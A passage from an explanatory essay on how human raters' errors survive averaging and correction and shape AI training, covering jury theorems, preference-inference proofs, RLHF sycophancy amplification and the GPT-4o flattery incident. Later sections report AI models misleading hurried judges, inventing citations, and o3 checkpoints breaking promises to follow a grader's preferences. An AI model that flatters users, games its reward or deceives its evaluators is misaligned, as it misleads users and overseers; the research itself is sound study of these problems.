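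The size of these adjustments makes the bias look larger than it is. Buses run late unpredictably, so even a perfect forecaster would predict delays closer to the average than the actual delays. But this can't explain the finding that matters here, which is that the adjustments shrank when time became costly.

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, by contrast, paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. One possible reason is that few of them knew how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, so thinking more could not help them much, whereas the bus participants had the relevant information in front of them.

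Other evidence fits the account less well. In an earlier study, mentally depleted people adjusted less, as expected if adjustment takes effort, but *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that grogginess after being woken at night did not strengthen anchoring. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* attributes anchoring to overweighting prior beliefs, in which case more time might change little. People also sometimes think too long. Murawski and Bossaerts's participants kept searching well after the average gain had dropped to zero. Lieder and Griffiths themselves think it is too early to know how well people use their mental resources, and present their approach as a way of building models rather than a standard for grading people. A researcher who can keep revising the assumed burden of thinking will eventually fit many results, so the best evidence for the approach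 comes from experiments that change that burden, like the one with the buses.

Whether a bias sensibly saved effort matters little for training. A rater paid a fixed sum per comparison earns less per hour by taking longer and is seldom penalized for mistakes, so answering quickly may be rational for the rater even when it gives the developer wrong answers. The developer can change these incentives by paying for time or rewarding accuracy. The bus experiments suggest that this would reduce some errors when raters already have what they need to find the answer.

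### Telling the three limits apart

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines the right answer as the one a person would give if bias, ignorance and limits on thinking were all removed at once. Removing them one at a time can show which one caused a mistake. A researcher points out the bias, supplies the missing information, or gives the person more time and tools, and sees which change corrects the error.

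In the Linda problem, pointing out the bias should be enough. Once people hear that the description makes the longer statement *sound* more likely, and that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, they can correct their answer in seconds without learning anything more about Linda.

In the knapsack problem, by contrast, all the information is already on the screen. Warning the person about the habit of keeping early items may help a little, but they still won't know which set is best. The error reliably goes away only after the person or a computer has searched through the combinations.

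A comparison of two tram networks can involve all three limits. Suppose a reply recommends the northern network and describes it at length, but dismisses the southern one in two lines. A rater prefers the northern network. When told that the longer description may have swayed them, the rater becomes less confident but still doesn't know which network is better. The rater then receives passenger counts showing that most commuters live in the south, which seem to favor the southern network decisively. But someone works out that southern passengers would all have to change at one station, which can't handle them at rush hour, so the northern network is better. The rater's first answer was right for a bad reason, and the passenger counts without this computation would have led them to the wrong answer.

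The order of the steps therefore affects what the test appears to show. If a question needs all three kinds of help, each may seem useless when a researcher tries it alone. A proper experiment would have eight groups, one for every combination of the three, including a group with no help. Even then, the categories overlap, since pointing out a bias usually gives people something new to think about. People who are given time also may not use it. *Pause before action* proposes a short wait before answering as an easy aid to judgment, but the philosophers who had to wait before judging moral cases were still swayed by the cases' order and wording.

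The researcher also needs a gold answer to score the groups. For a town with ten possible tram links, a computer can evaluate all 1,024 networks against an agreed measure, such as average journey time, and the researcher can hide the result from the raters. For a city with 50 possible links, the researcher may have no gold answer, because there are more than a quadrillion networks to evaluate.

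## Why more answers do not remove the errors

Nobody can work out which of a quadrillion tram networks is best, but a developer might still hope to get a good answer from people. The developer could try asking so many people that their mistakes cancel out, or learning how people go wrong and correcting for it. Each method removes some errors, and we can say fairly precisely which ones.

### Averaging the errors away

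Suppose many people estimate the interest on the ten-year loan, which really comes to about 2,150 euros. Each makes slips of their own, and these scatter the estimates with a standard deviation of 500 euros. They also share a faulty shortcut, which pulls the average estimate down to 1,800. The scatter is random error, and the shared shortfall of 350 euros is systematic error. If the slips are independent, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

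(systematic error)² + (random scatter)² / n

A single estimate is typically wrong by about 610 euros, the average of 100 estimates by about 354, and the average of a million by 350. Adding people reduces only the part of the error that varies from person to person, so the 350-euro error they share remains.

Votes behave similarly. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered judges who choose between two answers by majority. Each judge is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as judges join. For three judges that chance is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 60 per cent, it is about 65 per cent for three judges and about 98 per cent for 101.

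The theorem also implies that when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each judge is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 35 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time. In the original loan example, where 30 raters in 100 chose correctly, a larger panel would have made the wrong verdict more likely.

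### Judges who share their mistakes

Real judges are rarely independent, even if they never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes become correlated when something influences several of them at once, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or even a hot room. Raters who compare two AI replies all read the same replies and the same instructions, so one smoothly written mistake can mislead them all. The strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect among raters at a single contractor would be another shared influence.

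Suppose three quarters of the questions come with helpful evidence, and each judge answers 70 per cent of those correctly. The other quarter come with misleading evidence, and each judge answers only 30 per cent of those correctly. Every judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but large panels do much worse than Condorcet's formula predicts.

| Judges | Independent, each right 60% | Independent, each right 40% | Shared evidence, each right 60% overall |
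|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

A million judges would also be right 75 per cent of the time, because the majority is almost always right when the evidence helps and almost always wrong when it misleads. Averaging is still worth doing, since it is more accurate than relying on one judge. But nearly all the remaining errors fall on the misleading questions, where the panel gives a confident wrong answer.

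Looking at the misleading questions separately does not make the theorem apply. The judges' votes may well be independent on those questions, since the judges no longer share an unknown influence, but they are wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, since the details that make independence plausible tend to make competence implausible.

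More varied judges might share fewer mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far this works for AI judges by testing nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Their majority vote was right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than it would have been if their errors were independent, and it did little or no better than the best single judge.

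A standard formula shows why adding judges would not help much. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, averaging n votes is equivalent to averaging n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.39, nine votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above about 2.6. People's votes may well be less correlated than language models' votes, but any positive correlation limits how much extra votes can help.

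Agreement among raters does not rule out a shared error either. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed the ratings that three experts and five crowdworkers gave to summaries of news articles, 1,600 summaries in all. Both panels were consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 is perfect. Yet the correlation between the two panels' averages did not exceed 0.072 for any of the four qualities they rated.

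The crowdworkers' scores were not random, because they depended on which article a summary came from, but they hardly depended on which system had written the summary. More crowdworkers would therefore have measured the same thing more precisely, without showing a developer which system wrote better summaries. The study does not establish that the experts were right. They had seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably made them agree more.

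### Random labels and learnable errors

Neural networks can learn to classify images even when most of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels about 11 were correct and each of the nine wrong digits had about 10. The best network still recognised over 90 per cent of new digits. This result might suggest that biased ratings would do little harm.

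The network succeeded because the correct label was still slightly more common than any other, and the wrong labels roughly cancelled out. Detecting such a small difference took a lot of data. The network reached 90 per cent accuracy with 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, but needed 10,000 when there were 50.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. Suppose a share q of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread equally across the wrong classes. With K classes, the correct label has a share of 1 − q and each wrong one q / (K − 1), so the correct label is the most common whenever q is below (K − 1) / K. Below that threshold, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows. The threshold is 90 per cent for ten digits and 50 per cent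 for a choice between two replies, which is the same as Condorcet's.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise in which some wrong digits were more common than others. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. But in all these tests, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the digit and never on the particular image, so the network had no way to learn which images people would get wrong.

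Raters' mistakes depend on the particular reply. In *AGI Ruin*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that these errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so whatever best predicts raters' answers must predict their errors too.

Suppose one image in a hundred shows a 7 with a bar through it, and the labellers, who have never seen a 7 written that way, call it a 4. Then 99 per cent of the labels are correct, compared with 11 per cent in the experiment. But the network will still learn to label a barred 7 as a 4, and more labels from the same people will reinforce the error.

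The experiments and Yudkowsky's claim are therefore compatible. Training can remove scattered errors, and can even produce a model more accurate than its raters. But it preserves errors wherever most people make the same mistake about a recognisable kind of case. How often that happens is an empirical question that neither the experiments nor the claim settles. Yudkowsky also concludes that a system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters, but that depends on what very strong optimisation does, and regular errors alone do not establish it.

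A learner may also fail to learn a regular error if it is rare or complicated, because a simple rule without exceptions fits limited data almost as well as one that includes the error. This would help with barred 7s if there were only a few of them, but not with the loans, where the raters' rule (the loan with the lower rate costs less) is simpler than the correct one.

### Inferring what biased people want

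Developers can correct a predictable error if they know about it. If 101 independent judges were each right only 40 per cent of the time, a developer who knew this could reverse their majority verdict and be right 98 per cent of the time. But a developer cannot tell from the votes alone whether to reverse the verdict, and also needs a model of how the judges err. If 60 per cent of judges choose reply B over reply A, B may be correct and the judges right 60 per cent of the time, or A may be correct and the judges right 40 per cent of the time.

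Researchers have tried to build such models for preferences. Most methods for inferring what people want from what they do assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that such a method would misread someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. Their alternative considers many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

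P(combination, given the choices) ∝ P(choices, given the combination) × P(combination)

Hyperbolic discounting models impatience by counting a reward d days away at only 1 / (1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so $100 today is preferred. But $110 in 31 days counts as about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as about $3.23, so the larger reward is preferred. Someone who discounts like this will plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one when it is close.

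In one of their examples, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a model that leaves out impatience, the likely explanation is that the person prefers doughnuts and the café visit is noise. The model of Evans and colleagues assigns a 59 per cent probability to the person preferring the café, because the person took a longer route there that avoided the doughnut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also concluded that the person preferred the café.

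That is a slim majority, with a margin of error of 7 points. The comparison also tests whether the model reasons as people do, since the person was fictional and had no preference to discover. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human judgment. Their method requires the researcher to list the possible biases in advance, and even then several explanations often remain possible. For example, if a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, the person may have gone that way because they wrongly believed it was open.

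### Opposite preferences behind the same choice

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observation can determine people's preferences without a list of their biases. The argument has four steps.

1. A reward function R gives a score to every action in every situation, and represents what a person wants. A planner p turns wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning and biases. The behaviour π is therefore p(R).
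2. Suppose an observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Watching the person for longer would then add nothing.
3. Take any reward function at all. Some planner ignores its input and always produces π, so this reward function fits the behaviour too. Observation alone rules out no preference.
4. Take any pair (p, R) that fits, and define a planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Someone who wants the reverse of everything in R, and pursues it exactly backwards, behaves identically.

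For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, and he can beat her only if he holds two tens to go with the two on the table. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two desires are opposites in this hand, but either explanation fully accounts for her choice.

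The same holds for a rater who prefers the reply recommending the more expensive loan. The rater may want the cheaper loan and have miscalculated, or may want the more expensive one and have calculated correctly. Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but the choice alone does not rule it out. An AI system that guesses what the rater wants and acts on it could cause a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, the loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour.

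### Why simplicity does not settle it

The proof in step 3 is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann admit. Scientists face similar problems all the time, because any set of measurements fits countless theories, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to infer a person's preferences from their behavior.

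One measure of an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Any reward function (what the person wants) and planner (how they choose actions) that fit the behaviour also generate it, so their program cannot be much shorter. But the programs for some absurd explanations are hardly longer than this minimum. One such explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever they do in every situation, which would mean they never make a mistake.

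The sensible explanation is probably longer than these because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each case. For instance, anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim about length with examples and call it a conjecture. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

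Program length depends on the programming language, but inventing a language that makes the sensible explanation very short would require already knowing the answer. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

People often infer one another's wishes correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One such assumption is that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake. These beliefs cannot come from observation alone. Knowing how Alice reached her decision would also help an observer, but only if they could tell which of her thoughts were about cards and which were about Bob.

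The result is more damaging when the necessary assumptions are more controversial. The loan example only requires assuming that someone who is asked which loan is cheaper is trying to name the cheaper one, and few people would object to that. The students who wanted $7.12 for their mugs are a harder case, because interpreting their price requires assuming either that ownership biased them or that they had really grown attached to the mugs.

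### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A narrower approach corrects for errors in the evaluator's beliefs but not in their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. They sometimes rewarded it by mistake when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

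In the formal version, a behaviour has features, such as "grasps the ball", each present to some degree. The evaluator attaches a fixed value to each feature. The true worth of a behaviour and the score it receives are then

worth = sum over features of (true strength × value)

score = sum over features of (strength the evaluator believes in × value)

The developer knows the scores, the true strengths and the believed strengths, and must work out the values. The developer can then use the values to calculate the worth of any behaviour, including behaviour the evaluator misjudged.

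Lang and Forré give an example in which computer code has four relevant features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code works. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to a program that they believe works but has none of the other features. They have missed a security flaw. If they never notice a security flaw in any program, no score depends on the value they give to such flaws, and the scores are even compatible with the evaluator liking them. Now suppose the evaluator sees another working program, notices its security flaw and gives it −3. A security flaw must then be worth −8, so the developer can correct the first program's score from 5 to −3, although the evaluator still has not noticed its flaw.

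More generally, the main theorem shows that the developer can recover the worth of every behaviour if each behaviour's true features are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the examples. Otherwise, different values may produce the same scores, and the developer cannot tell from the scores which values are correct. In practice, evaluators can overlook a problem many times, but they must notice each kind of problem at least sometimes for the developer to recover their values.

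The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model of those beliefs is enough if it can reproduce every combination of worths and scores that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a capable AI model's internal representations. A version of the same AI model, told to think like a typical evaluator or taken from an earlier stage of training, would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments on it.

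Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs would correct only for mistaken beliefs. The theory treats the evaluator's values as correct and constant, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. If an evaluator knows that a reply is padded and rewards its length anyway, the theory counts length as something the evaluator values.

### Carrying an error model over to hard questions

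A developer could reply that they can measure how people err instead of guessing. Many questions have gold answers, so the developer can fit a model to raters' errors on those questions and apply it to questions without gold answers.

Modelling the raters' errors can work very well on similar questions. Suppose the developer finds that 90 per cent of raters choose the loan with the lower rate when it is cheaper, and 70 per cent choose it when it is not. In a new case, 70 raters out of 100 choose the lower-rate loan. The error model implies that the other loan is cheaper, because about 90 raters would have chosen the lower-rate loan if it were the cheaper one. The corrected verdict is right, and collecting more votes would not have produced it.

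Suppose the question is which of two ways to finance a railway will cost less over sixty years, and nobody has a gold answer. Raters may find this harder and choose the lower rate 70 per cent of the time when it is cheaper and 50 per cent of the time when it is not. Then 70 votes out of 100 mean that the lower rate is cheaper, and a developer who uses the old error model will reverse a correct majority. To find out which error model applies, the developer would need gold answers to questions like this one.

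Questions with gold answers are also an unrepresentative sample. If experts cannot recognise a kind of flaw and no check detects it, the gold answers will contain no examples of it. An error model based on one group of raters may also be wrong for another, as the two panels in Narayanan's study suggest.

The reply is still partly right. Lang and Forré show by example that if people can recognise a flaw in some programs, a developer can learn how much they mind it in others. They also suggest training only on cases where the model of beliefs is accurate, which should include more than the cases people judge correctly.

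Some errors also seem more likely than others to carry over from questions a developer can check to questions the developer can't. If raters overrate assertive replies on checkable questions, they probably do so on other questions too, because they are responding to the style of the reply. Mistakes that come from missing knowledge or unfinished computation depend on the question itself, so measuring how often raters misjudge a cracked beam reveals little about their mistakes on a newly invented concrete.

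## What training does with human errors

Some human errors remain after both averaging and correction, and a developer who trains a model on people's answers also trains it on those errors. How much harm the errors do depends on whether the model learns to copy the answers or to produce whatever people approve of.

### Copying answers and seeking approval

In the original loan example, where 70 out of 100 raters preferred the wrong reply, a model that copied their choices exactly would name the wrong loan 70 per cent of the time. The model trained on their approval did so 95 per cent of the time with the penalty constant β at 0.25, and would do so more than 99.9 per cent of the time with β at 0.1. A perfect copy makes each mistake only as often as people do, but training for approval can make the mistake more frequent, because the wrong reply still scores higher than the right one however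 often the model already gives it.

The same process reduces errors when most raters are right. If only 30 of the 100 raters had preferred the wrong reply, a model that copied them would have named the wrong loan 30 per cent of the time. Training for approval with β at 0.25 would have cut the model's error rate from 40 per cent to about 2 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to train for approval rather than copying wherever raters are mostly right.

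Training on approval works badly for qualities that raters don't check. A model trained to imitate a careful scholar will mostly cite papers that exist, but if raters never look up references, a model trained on their approval gets no more reward for real citations than for invented ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented references as a clear example of reward hacking, or scoring well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Raters would have to look up the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, which takes a lot of work.

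### How much a behaviour changes

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a formula for how much any behaviour changes when a developer optimises a fixed reward. They start from the ideal solution for RLHF. Here s is 1/β, so a larger s means stronger optimisation pressure, and g is 1 if a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. All averages below are over the starting model's replies to one prompt.

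1. Training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(s × r), where r is its reward, and divides by Z, the average of exp(s × r), so that the probabilities still add up to 1.
2. The new share of endorsing replies is therefore average[g × exp(s × r)] / Z.
3. The old share is average[g]. Subtracting it gives a change of (average[g × exp(s × r)] − average[g] × Z) / Z.
4. Since Z is itself the average of exp(s × r), the expression in brackets is the definition of a covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

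change in the behaviour = covariance(g, exp(s × r)) / Z

The behaviour becomes more common if replies that show it tend to have a high exponentiated reward, and rarer if they tend to have a low one. The same derivation holds if g measures length, an assertive tone or correctness instead of flattery.

Suppose 30 per cent of the starting model's replies endorse the false belief and score 1, while the others score 0. At s = 1, exp(s × r) is 2.718 for endorsing replies and 1 for the rest, so Z is 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7, or 1.515. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.718 − 1), or 0.361. Dividing it by Z gives the rise in the share of endorsing replies, which is 24 percentage points, to 54 per cent. The share is 76 per cent at s = 2 and 98 per cent at s = 5. If the endorsing replies had scored one unit lower than the others, their share would have fallen to 14 per cent at s = 1 and 5 per cent at s = 2.

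The factor 0.3 × 0.7 would be close to zero for a model that almost never endorses the belief. Such a model is effectively safe from the amplification only under moderate pressure, although Shapira and colleagues conclude more generally that a model confident of the facts, whatever the user thinks, is effectively safe. A model that endorses the belief in one reply out of 1,000 would endorse it in 0.7 per cent of replies at s = 2, but in 96 per cent at s = 10.

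Average scores can also mislead a developer about whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose that correcting replies all score 1, while nine in ten endorsing replies score 0 and the rest score 4. Endorsing replies then average only 0.4. At s = 0.1 the endorsing share falls from 30 to 29 per cent, as the averages suggest, so a developer who tried this reward in a short training run would see sycophancy fall. At s = 1 the share rises to 50 per cent, because the exponential gives the few very high scores so much weight.

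Developers can apply the same pressure without further training by generating several replies and showing the user the one with the highest score. If 30 per cent of replies endorse the belief and all of these outscore the rest, the user sees an endorsing reply whenever at least one of the N candidates endorses it. The probability is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which is 51 per cent for two candidates and 97 per cent for ten. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny difference in reward is as harmful as a large one.

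### From rater bias to a reward gap

The reward favours endorsing replies because raters did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so a gap of one unit means that about 73 per cent of raters prefer the endorsing reply. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on a prompt by looking only at pairs that contain one endorsing and one correcting reply:

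bias = average over these pairs of ln[P(endorsing reply preferred) / P(correcting reply preferred)]

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this bias equals the average reward of replies that endorse minus the average reward of replies that correct. Weak optimisation therefore makes endorsement more common when the bias is positive and rarer when it is negative.

Raters can favour endorsing replies in most pairs without producing a positive bias. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer the endorsing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but 99 per cent reject it in the tenth because it is so crude. The average log-odds of preferring the endorsing reply is then −0.28, so the reward favours correction.

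A slight bias can still do great harm under strong pressure. If 55 per cent of raters prefer the endorsing reply in every pair, the gap is only 0.2 units. At s = 1, this raises the endorsing share from 30 to 34 per cent. At s = 10, the share reaches 76 per cent, the same as for a gap of one unit at s = 2.

These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. If raters' choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the bias guarantees a gap only if it exceeds a margin that depends on the reward model's error. Real training could therefore produce more or less sycophancy than the theory predicts.

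Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such gaps by adding a mistaken hint to factual questions, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then generated new replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

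Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt judges the replies to it. Chatbot Arena's users vote on their own conversations, and their preference for replies that agree with them is consistent with this conjecture.

### Which flaws survive review

Reviewers who only accept or reject work also select for what they approve of. Suppose they read 100 drafts, of which 15 have obvious flaws and 5 have subtle ones, and catch 90 per cent of the obvious flaws and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. On average, 1.5 drafts with obvious flaws and 4 with subtle flaws get through. The review helps a lot, cutting the number of flawed drafts from 20 to 5.5. But 73 per cent of the remaining flawed drafts have subtle flaws, compared with 25 per cent before, and another review by the same people would catch few of these. Much of the concern about undetected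 errors in automated research comes from this shift towards subtle flaws.

However, subtle flaws are slightly less common among the accepted drafts (4.7 per cent) than among all drafts (5 per cent). Suppose reviewers also reject 30 per cent of the 80 sound drafts, perhaps because honest caveats make those drafts look weaker. Then 56 sound drafts pass, and 6.5 per cent of the accepted drafts have subtle flaws. If a developer repeatedly trains a model to write drafts like the accepted ones and has the same reviewers judge the new drafts, the figure reaches 19 per cent after ten rounds. A flaw spreads when drafts that contain it are approved more often than the average draft, as the covariance formula also implies.

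### An experiment with hurried judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this effect on real people. The researchers gave a language model questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). For each question, the model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined which answer counted as correct.

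The researchers used RLHF to train two versions of the model. One version's reward model was built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other's was built from Chatbot Arena votes. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, and paid them more for being right. In a separate task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program written by another model was correct. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem.

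Training made people approve of the answers more often but barely made the answers more correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, rose sharply. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
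|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated judgments | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first reading version, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. People used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

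The experiment had clear limits even in 2024. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the judges had very little time. No large collection of human judgments of programs existed, so the programming reward came from a simulation that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. The simulation was a fairly good substitute, since its judgments correlated with people's at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people.

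In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in the code. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, and the model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of it. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model could not reward it for being right. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

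Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model, and added instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original researchers told them that the missing information was intentional, because real judges often can't read everything either.

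This rerun seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people. But it covered only one of the three versions and used no human judges, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even if they did, people might have accepted fewer errors overall. At the original false positive rates, they would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training (46.7 per cent of 51) and about 20 afterwards (70.2 per cent of 28).

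The original experiment is still informative about a narrower case, where neither the model nor the source of its reward can work out the right answer. Training can then make answers more convincing but not more accurate. Some hard questions are like this, such as how well a new concrete will hold up over a hundred years.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One example is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

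Training for the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The company's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but it had no release test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted.

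A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor test for flattery, because flattery pleases users. Still, OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake, and the company published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has led real products to mislead people, but they distinguish this from optimising for the judgments of paid raters. OpenAI also recognised the problem within days, whereas a slightly wrong answer to a hard question might never draw a complaint, because it is harder to notice than flattery in millions of conversations.

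### Models that side with the grader

In the covariance formula, a behaviour spreads because it happened to earn a high reward in training. A model might also learn a more general strategy of finding out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

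The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise more often than the second.

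Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion and 24 per cent when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. A developer who saw only the 24 and 9 per cent figures might have thought the late checkpoint was more honest. But it kept its promises in that case because of the grader, since the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

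In tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between two equivalent ways of writing a loop, the checkpoints also followed the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Their response to disagreements between users and developers changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports an isolated example in which a late checkpoint, asked for a random odd number and shown a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers, returned 4.

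The checkpoints came from a single training run without safety training, so these results don't show how the released o3 behaves. The documents described an automatic grader, and a model might respond differently to what it learns about human raters. But if training produces a general tendency to follow the judge, human errors could do harm even on questions that no rater saw. For example, a model that has learned from other sources that people trust long answers could give a long wrong answer even if no rater had rewarded one before.

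### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

A developer could try to avoid the judge's mistakes by asking the model what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it is hard to train a model to answer such questions truthfully. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video they rate highest. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some form represent what happened to the camera, but the raters see only what looks like a safe diamond.

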